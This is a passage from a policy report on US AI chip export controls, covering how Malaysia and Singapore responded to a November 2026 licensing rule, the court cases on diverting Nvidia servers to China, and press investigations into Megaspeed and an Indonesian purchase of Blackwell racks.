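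Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, who succeeded Zafrul, made a similar complaint on 1 December 2026, telling parliament that he had asked the US for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

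He has a point, since Nvidia, the server makers and BIS probably know more about Malaysia's larger buyers than its own customs service does. But Malaysia's lack of information is partly its own choice. It could require importers to register AI servers, or data centres to identify their customers, and it had done neither by mid-November 2026. An American list would also miss some buyers who bought through resellers, though the November rule should soon give BIS much better records of new purchases.

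Malaysia's response to Megaspeed shows how much it relied on others to raise concerns. On 10 November, Johari said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, according to Teoh, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether its chips had left the country. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates later that month, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them.

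The government acted quickly, though it had no duty to enforce the American blacklist. It may have been worried about losing access to chips, but the scandal had also made inaction embarrassing, so it's hard to say how much the blacklisting alone contributed.

### Investment, sovereignty and suspicion

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 43.9 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that they attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

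Malaysia therefore may drive away half its market if it investigates Chinese customers too aggressively, but if it seems careless about smuggling, the US can withhold the chips that all its data centres need. Controlling exports while leaving data centres free to choose their customers was a sensible way to satisfy Washington without upsetting Chinese investors, at least until the US decided to regulate the data centres itself.

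Malaysian companies faced financial costs before the new rule began. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that lenders had held up about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects while they waited to see what Washington would do. YTL Power, whose group counts Megaspeed as a possible major customer of its data centres, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. Some of that loss reflected doubts about Megaspeed, but the wider freeze also affected companies that nobody had accused of smuggling.

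Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has framed the dispute as one over Malaysia's right to choose its investors. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

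Despite that headline, it's unclear whether Anwar was describing the November BIS rule. He spoke of a condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the US, whereas the rule is mainly about AI chips going into Malaysia and about data centres with Chinese customers. He may have been talking about another part of the trade negotiations, or have mixed the two up. His speech is good evidence that Malaysia objects to limits on Chinese investment, but weak evidence that it has accepted the licence requirement.

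Singapore has objected more to how people use its trade figures. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, but a senior official said that chips shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, Fortune reported. Companies often place orders through a Singapore office and take delivery elsewhere, so large billings there are not a sign of smuggling. However, 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at the time was more than US$1 billion, so the official's figure does not rule out a US$390 million fraud.

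When a reporter asked Shanmugam about American lawmakers' suspicions, he said he assumed Singapore was not the only place the servers went, and that in this case they had gone on to a country other than China. That was true as far as anyone knew, but a smuggler trying to hide a Chinese buyer would also ship the servers to Malaysia first.

The US case is based on these gaps between national laws. Malaysia checks chips when they leave but doesn't license their arrival, and Singapore can prosecute only if someone has lied or committed another local offence. A Chinese company that buys through a front company in Malaysia and keeps the servers there may never come to either government's attention. Even if both governments enforce their laws perfectly, some sales that the US forbids will go ahead.

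The November 2026 rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their exports to the US, or a lower status under US export controls, which would mean licence requirements for more goods. Either could cost Malaysia far more than losing some AI servers. Anwar has put the country's exports to the US at 100 billion ringgit, about US$24 billion.

The threat may be hard to carry out. Malaysia can point to its permit requirement, its seizures and its instructions to data centres, so Washington would have to argue that Malaysia tolerates evasion despite these measures. Punishing Malaysia would also hurt American companies with large investments there, including Google, which has a US$15 billion project. China is also watching how the region responds. Asked about Malaysia in June 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said China opposed "coercing other countries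 to restrict their cooperation with China".

### How governments responded to the November rule

On 18 November, the day before the US AI chip rule took effect, Johari said Malaysia's data centres must comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry had asked US officials to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treated data-centre services for third parties. It was waiting for an official answer before notifying the 117 approved projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 19 November, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

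Singapore took much the same approach. Josephine Teo, its digital development minister, said the government was talking to the US and to businesses, and would not condone companies using Singapore to breach foreign laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with the US on enforcing chip export controls while it investigated whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). His message was friendlier than the home affairs ministry's complaint 12 days earlier, though Singapore could help the US with enforcement without making American export rules part of its own law.

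Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 6 December that he had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could be harmed. He had discussed the matter with Lawrence Wong and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He thought ASEAN countries would have a stronger case if they adopted a common position.

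Indonesia and Thailand face the same licence requirement as Malaysia and Singapore, so all four would benefit from faster approvals and clearer rules. They may find it harder to agree on what to offer in return. A shared register of AI servers, for example, would help Singapore find out what happened to the servers it sent to Malaysia, but it could expose the Chinese customers that Malaysia wants to keep.

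## Court records: what prosecutions show about diversion routes

Singapore's investigators could trace the servers in their fraud case only as far as Malaysia. US prosecutors say they have traced other servers to China, and their court filings are the most detailed public accounts of how diversion works. Their largest diversion case is against a co-founder of Supermicro, one of the two server makers that Nvidia asked in 2024 to check whether customers still had their machines.

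### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors don't name Supermicro, but the company confirmed the same day that the three were associated with it and said it was not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

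The alleged scheme depended on a buyer in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at Company-1 to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China, although nobody involved had a licence to send them there. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

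Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total diverted over the two years could therefore be anywhere between those figures, and prosecutors did not estimate it in March.

The smugglers may have sent the burst of shipments in spring 2025 to beat a licensing deadline. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, suppliers would have needed a licence to send such servers to Southeast Asia from 15 May, and the Trump administration did not drop the rule until 13 May. A front company that could buy freely in April might have faced questions from BIS in June. Prosecutors gave no reason for the timing in their announcement. If the deadline was the reason, the smugglers were responding to the licence requirement before it was due to take effect.

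Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas with copied labels, to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff after the real servers had gone. The defendants allegedly used some of them for a company audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, but don't say whether the officials were deceived. The Information's unnamed sources had described customers moving serial numbers between machines in 2024, and the indictment makes their account more credible.

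Supermicro's compliance staff reportedly grew suspicious as Company-1 ordered more. They put holds on shipments and started audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

Prosecutors did not say in March what had started the investigation. They had surveillance footage from the warehouse and described messages on encrypted apps, but they could have obtained both after they suspected the group. If someone at Supermicro reported Company-1, Supermicro's checks did some good despite Liaw, but if the tip came from a rival broker or an intelligence agency, they may have achieved very little.

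### A guilty plea and a new defendant

Liaw resigned all his positions the day after his arrest and has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun has pleaded guilty, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* cites newly unsealed court documents for the plea.

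Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Sun entered the plea on 8 October and also admitted obstructing justice. Patel also reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to the defence.

Sun's plea is much stronger evidence than the indictment, because he admitted crimes that the government would otherwise have had to prove. The plea makes it hard to doubt that somebody ran such a scheme, but it doesn't settle whether Liaw directed it. If Sun testifies, a jury may have to decide how far to believe him, given that he hopes for a shorter sentence.

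On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao and named the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The defendants diverted servers "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao heads a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

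Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies to hide who really ordered the servers, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). That article values the diverted servers at around $2.5 billion, the figure prosecutors gave in March for everything Company-1 bought. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000 and says Shao, Liaw and Chang face the same three conspiracy counts.

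Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. The US charges are consistent with Singapore's decision not to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive, because Singapore was investigating a possible false statement, while US prosecutors have to prove a conspiracy to export without a licence.

### Other American cases

US prosecutors brought charges in at least five other AI chip cases in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the latest reported status of each case, but some defendants may have entered pleas since.

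| Case and date | Alleged route to China | Chips | Value | Main charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, Texas, October 2025 | From the US, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | H100, H200 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Smuggling, unlawful export activities | Both pleaded guilty |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Florida, November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; agents stopped 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments | Conspiracy to export illegally | Charged |
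| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, November and December 2025 | From US warehouses, with false customers in the US and third countries | A100, H100, H200 | $30.3 million of goods detained | Export conspiracy (Yuan), smuggling conspiracy (Gong) | In custody, December 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, March 2026; Shao, December 2026 | Taiwan, then Company-1 in Southeast Asia | H100, H200, B200 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Conspiracy to violate export law, smuggle and defraud the US | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges |
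| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Thailand | Servers with controlled chips | Millions of dollars | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Charged |
| Greg Lui, California, October 2026 | Malaysia and Singapore | Servers with controlled chips | More than $300 million | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrested |

Hsu's conviction was the first in an AI chip diversion case, according to Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston (quoted in KEDT, 2025). It came three years after the October 2022 controls. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing planned for February 2026.

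The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to the charges against Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Tyler Fox, a BIS special agent, swore an affidavit against Yuan.

In May 2025, a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets of goods in a New Jersey warehouse. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) reports that an undercover agent found two men there covering Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that doesn't seem to exist. One of them said the relabeling was for "export purposes" and that they probably shouldn't discuss it. Agents removed the goods. The people waiting for the goods concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them, so they offered $1 million for their return.

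Before paying, they sent six people, at least four of them employees of Yuan's company, to count the chips. They wired the money to an account the government had set up. When their trucks arrived the next morning, BIS formally detained the goods. Someone in the group's chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through a company called Janford Realtor, according to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. The four defendants, two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all lived in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

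In the Thailand case, the defendants sought chips from a hardware company in California, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. They allegedly began conspiring in mid-2023.

Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a dealer near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he smuggled servers to China through third countries using false paperwork (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). In one order he allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). That is about $280,000 each. At that price, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would have bought about 1,800 servers, though the true number may be lower because the B200 machines in that case probably cost more.

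### What the schemes have in common

Every case in the table involves at least one company between the supplier and the Chinese buyer, and prosecutors usually allege that somebody lied about the end user. Some of these companies were shells, while others, such as Lui's and Yuan's, had a real business. A supplier that checked only whether its customer existed might have caught the shells but would have missed the others.

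Malaysia appears in three of the six cases, and Singapore and Thailand in two each. This somewhat supports BIS's choice of countries for the November 2026 rule. Neither Indonesia nor Brazil is in the table, although the public charges from March omit Company-1's location. Investigators may also find more smuggling through Malaysia because they look there more often.

False descriptions of the goods are common too. Hsu's group and the people in the New Jersey warehouse allegedly passed AI chips off as ordinary computer parts, much as the shipper did in Malaysia's October 2026 airport seizure. Such a shipment would appear in a trade database under the wrong product, if at all.

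The payments may have been the clearest warning. Money from China funded Hsu's purchases, and two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to Kovar. A shipping company has no obvious use for that many servers. BIS's 2025 red flags depend largely on what customers say about themselves. The source of a payment is harder to disguise, although the supplier at the top of the chain may see only a payment from its usual dealer.

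### How much the suppliers knew

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the three men had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened their own investigation. The prosecutors' account partly supports him, because they say the dummy servers were meant to fool the company's compliance staff. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, though Fortune reports that it had run afoul of export controls before.

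But Liaw was a director and a senior executive, and BIS says an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If the charges are true, some people at Supermicro were arranging sales that others there were trying to stop. BIS could hold the company responsible for what Liaw knew even if he deceived it.

A red flag letter about Company-1 would have helped the compliance staff, but Supermicro would still have decided whether to ship, and Liaw had influence there. An "is informed" letter would have been harder to evade, because Supermicro would have needed BIS's permission for each sale the letter covered. The November 2026 rule would have had the same effect if Company-1 was in one of the four Southeast Asian countries on its list. Licensing officers might also have believed the false leases, but Liaw could not have overruled them.

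A better inspection might also have worked. Company-1 allegedly showed auditors servers in a warehouse more than a year after it started buying them. AI servers lose value quickly, so a real data-centre company has a strong reason to install them promptly. An inspector who asked to see the machines running would have learned a lot, since replicas can't run anything.

Hao Global's suppliers look more careless than deceived. Ganjei called the company a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it bought at least $60 million of chips from one American technology company, according to Fox. A few questions about its offices, staff and data centre should have raised doubts. But Hsu may have had answers ready, since others in the network allegedly told sellers the chips were for American customers.

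The seller probably had less reason to ask because its sale to a company in Texas wasn't an export and needed no licence. Domestic sales still need no licence under the November 2026 rule, so a smuggler who can buy in the United States can avoid the new country requirement at the point of sale.

If the firm that sold to Janford Realtor knew the buyer's name, it had a red flag much like the one in BIS's guidance, in which a bakery orders lasers. In Lui's case, the supplier was allegedly the smuggler. Nvidia or a server maker would have seen an American computer dealer ordering computers, which is normal. To detect a problem, they would have had to ask about EarthMade's customers and check the answers with someone other than EarthMade.

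The supplier in the Thailand case is probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, although prosecutors didn't name it. If so, two groups of alleged smugglers chose the same server maker. That could mean its checks were weak, or just that it sells a lot of Nvidia servers.

A government letter can stop a sale only if BIS already suspects the buyer. Hao Global's operation lasted from October 2024 to May 2025, so BIS would have had to know about the company within months of its first purchases. Suppliers' own checks don't depend on a tip, so they had a better chance of catching a new shell company, though much less chance of catching an established dealer or an executive on the supplier's own board.

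### How far to trust court records

Court records are better evidence than most press reports on diversion because lying in them is a crime and the other side can challenge them. In his sworn affidavit, Fox describes what undercover agents saw, the messages they read and the money that arrived.

Prosecutors choose what to include in court records. Fox says his affidavit is only meant to show probable cause, which is enough for an arrest but far less than a conviction requires. A defence lawyer would probably start with a message in it that Yuan sent when the goods were in government storage. He asked what the Hong Kong logistics company had to do with them, and said that the reply to investigators should be "based on the facts". Fox alleges that Yuan later helped prepare a false story.

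Officials' remarks to the press deserve more caution than the charges. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold servers to "the Chinese government". But Lui is charged with exporting without a licence, smuggling and money laundering, and prosecutors could prove all three without showing who ended up using the servers.

Dennis's total of roughly $974 million across four cases also combines different measures, adding diverted servers in New York, smuggled servers in California, exports and attempted exports in Texas, and wire payments in Florida. For Supermicro, he uses the $510 million that prosecutors attributed to a few weeks, although Company-1 had been buying for about two years. His total is a reasonable guide to the amounts prosecutors have specified, but it can't show how many chips reached China.

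These cases are also not a representative sample of diversion. American agents can watch a warehouse in New Jersey and arrest a dealer in California, so the cases tend to involve people, goods or money in the United States. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who buys from a local distributor and sells to Shenzhen is much harder for them to reach. In March, for example, prosecutors could charge Chang but could not arrest him in Taiwan.

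All six cases also concern chips that allegedly went to China or were on their way there. None involves a Chinese group that secretly owned a data centre in Malaysia and kept its servers there. Such arrangements may be rare, or they may leave investigators less evidence because they involve no false customs forms or onward shipments.

Prosecutions also come long after the sales. Lui's September 2026 indictment covers sales from 2023 and 2024, before BIS published its red flags for AI chips or Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers. If smugglers found a way around Nvidia's new checks in the summer of 2026, a court might not hear about it until 2028.

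## Press investigations: Megaspeed and an Indonesian purchase

The New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, in October 2025, more than a year before US prosecutors named it in the Supermicro case. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described how a Shanghai start-up had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian telecoms company.

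The two cases concern different problems, although some later articles present both as stories about chips reaching China. Reporters suspected that someone had smuggled some of Megaspeed's chips into China, but could not show it. In Indonesia, they found a Chinese company that probably did not need to smuggle chips, because it could use them while they stayed in Indonesia.

### Who owns Megaspeed

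Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters article based largely on business filings. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes 7Road as a gaming company with links to the Chinese state. Republican senator Tom Cotton called it a government-owned cloud company in a letter (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). These accounts agree that Megaspeed has Chinese origins, but those origins don't show who has owned it since.

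Megaspeed is wholly owned by Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Swiftdata was set up in October 2023, the month BIS announced that companies with Chinese ultimate parents would need a licence for AI chips wherever the companies were located. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose name Reuters spells Tan Yong Peng, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, just before the rule took effect on 17 November. Somebody may have wanted Megaspeed to have a Singaporean parent by then, but the dates don't prove it, and a company about to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips could have had other reasons to reorganise.

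In *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, a Straits Times report, Cheong and Lim (2025) describe trying to find Tan. The address of another company he owns was a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company. A virtual office can be a red flag for BIS, but this address was not Megaspeed's, so the visit mainly shows how hard Tan was to find.

The two companies' filings list only Tan and a company secretary as officers. According to press accounts, Alice Huang was managing director for eight months, until November 2023. But the Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chair and one of its key controllers at the time of Singapore's investigation, which began in 2025. Police later gave her a stern warning for playing down her role when they questioned her. A supplier that checked only the public register would not have identified one of the people running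 its customer.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked beyond Megaspeed's registered owner and found a web of "ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. A beneficial owner is someone who ultimately controls or profits from a company, even if another person holds the shares. Nvidia had said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. Both accounts could be right if the registered shareholders act on behalf of someone else.

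Ownership could determine whether the purchases were lawful, because the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Saying that Megaspeed "may have ties" is far from showing that its parent is based in China.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely. The New York Times put them at roughly $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS gives $4.6 billion for imports between 2022 and 2025, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives more than $4.8 billion for purchases over two years. These figures could be estimates of the same trade at different dates. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. That figure is so much higher than the others that it may include orders Nvidia never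 filled.

Megaspeed's accounts support a figure in the billions. According to AsiaOne, its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. It recorded only $844,555 of cash spent on investment in 2024. Companies normally record cash payments for servers as investment, so Megaspeed probably got most of its machines on credit, on lease or with money from its customers. None of these is improper. But whoever paid for the machines may have influenced where they went, so investigators might learn more from Megaspeed's lenders and customers than from its directors.

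### The gap between chips and data centres

In December 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation that compared the chips Megaspeed had imported with the data centres it said it had. This is a useful test because large data centres are difficult to hide or invent. At about $280,000 a server, the price in the Lui case, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 16,000 servers with eight chips each. They would draw about 160 megawatts before cooling, more than a tenth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. The real number of servers could be much lower, because newer ones cost more and some of the money may have gone on networking equipment, but even half as many would need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

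Bloomberg used trade documents, company data and interviews in several countries. According to Thairath Online, it found that the imports did not match the data centres, but found no clear evidence that anyone had illegally sent the chips to China.

A gap like this can have innocent explanations. Servers may be in a warehouse until a building is ready, or an operator may use a site it hasn't disclosed. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, according to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The official would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres.

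Nvidia's public assurances also became slightly weaker. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If 2 per cent of the $4.6 billion in hardware were missing, the missing products would be worth $92 million, almost as much as the Indonesian purchase. Nvidia may have chosen a cautious word because it had not finished counting.

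The list of data centres that Nvidia gave officials in Washington differed from both Megaspeed's public account and what the company had told people privately. In a Mandarin presentation for investors in 2024, Megaspeed had promoted a large computing project in an unnamed "specific area". It might have withheld the location to hide a site in China, or just to keep a customer's plans confidential.

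The New York Times reported suspicions that Megaspeed had made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Unlicensed re-exports were illegal throughout, but renting chips to Chinese companies generally needed no licence until November 2026. A list of Chinese customers would therefore have been poor evidence of smuggling, and renting might have made smuggling unnecessary.

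### The US and Singapore investigations

Officials had been investigating for months before these articles appeared. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang during their check at the company.

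This is probably the best-documented case of an AI chip supplier dropping a customer under government scrutiny, because two departments described the sequence of events on the record. They did not say that anyone asked Nvidia to stop selling. A request for records may have been enough to make Nvidia stop, since the company learned from it that investigators were interested in one of its biggest customers in the region. Commerce may also have sent a letter, which would be among the documents senators were seeking in December 2026.

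Nvidia defended Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after it had stopped selling to the company. The two positions are compatible, though they may look inconsistent, because a supplier can refuse new orders as a precaution while believing that the old chips are still in place. But anyone reading Nvidia's assurances would have judged them differently if they had known that the sales had stopped.

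Megaspeed was on Nvidia's private list for 17 months before BIS added it to the public Entity List. During that time, a dealer with spare servers might have had no way of knowing about the investigation or Nvidia's decision. Even Cotton seems not to have known about the investigation, since he asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, at least nine months after the department had started.

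Accounts also differ on whether Nvidia tried to influence the investigation. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce officials replied that the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. Another Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), dates the contact to August 2025.

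The departments' joint statement was meant to correct "inaccurate information", but they didn't specify which reports were wrong. They said the Justice Department took the lead after the June visit but gave no date, so a pause in August could fit their account. If the newspaper is right, Nvidia's informal dealings with the Commerce Department gave each side a chance to pressure the other.

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed an Entity List addition that barred Megaspeed from American chips, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba,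 according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Reuters. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. That standard did not require BIS to prove that any of them had diverted chips, and BIS did not claim to have proved it. The December 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case is stronger evidence against Megaspeed, although the company is not a defendant and the servers in that case may or may not be part of the $4.6 billion in imports.

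Singapore has not charged Megaspeed either, but police are still investigating it and six people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so police may find it hard to question them.

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025, that it cooperated with US inspections and that it takes export controls "extremely seriously". In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation into its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could answer the main question if the lawyers read each serial number from a running machine and let BIS compare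 the numbers with the suppliers' sales records. A total without serial numbers would be much less useful, especially after the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

### The change of leadership at Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports about his connection with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS filed the Entity List addition. The government had relied on Nvidia to check its own customers, and a company's checks are less reliable if senior managers have personal reasons to protect a buyer.

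There is no public proof that this happened. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 under Jensen Huang, which counts against the idea that he was protecting it by then. But Megaspeed had already acquired a large amount of Nvidia hardware, and it's unclear who at Nvidia approved those sales or what they knew about its owners. Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed therefore need confirmation from outside the company, such as from BIS or an independent auditor with access to the sites.

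### 32 server racks in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal's Indonesian story involves fewer chips than the Megaspeed case and a much clearer chain of companies. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack, a GB200 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The price was about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack.

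Indosat bought the racks after Aivres helped it find a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up whose founder also leads an AI institute at Fudan University. The newspaper's sources said that the founder's representatives took part in the negotiations and that INF signed the final contract. They said INF would use the chips to train models for finance and scientific research.

Inspur, a Chinese company that the US put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That minority stake does not put Aivres on the blacklist, but it gave Nvidia a good reason to look closely at where Aivres was selling.

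The servers are almost certainly in Indonesia, although PC Gamer reports that they reached "Chinese shores" and were installed in October 2025. According to the same article, export-control lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, which they could hardly have said if the racks had been sent to China without a licence. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, also defended the deal as ordinary business with a foreign customer, saying that American and Chinese companies go through "the same regulation". Both statements fit a hosting contract in which the racks run in Indonesia and INF uses them remotely from Shanghai.

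The legal position depends on what happened at each step. The table applies the rules of October 2025.

| Step | Was a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres within the United States | No |
| Aivres sells the racks to Indosat for use in Indonesia | No, unless Indosat's ultimate parent was Chinese |
| INF uses the racks remotely from Shanghai | Generally no, though a supplier might need one if it knew the work would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction |
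| Someone sends the racks to China, or hands them over to INF in Indonesia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

On the reported facts, only the first three steps took place, and none appears to have been unlawful. Some doubt remains because INF signed the contract, and a contract to buy the racks would have been very different from one to rent them. But the Journal named Indosat as the buyer, and the lawyers saw no breach.

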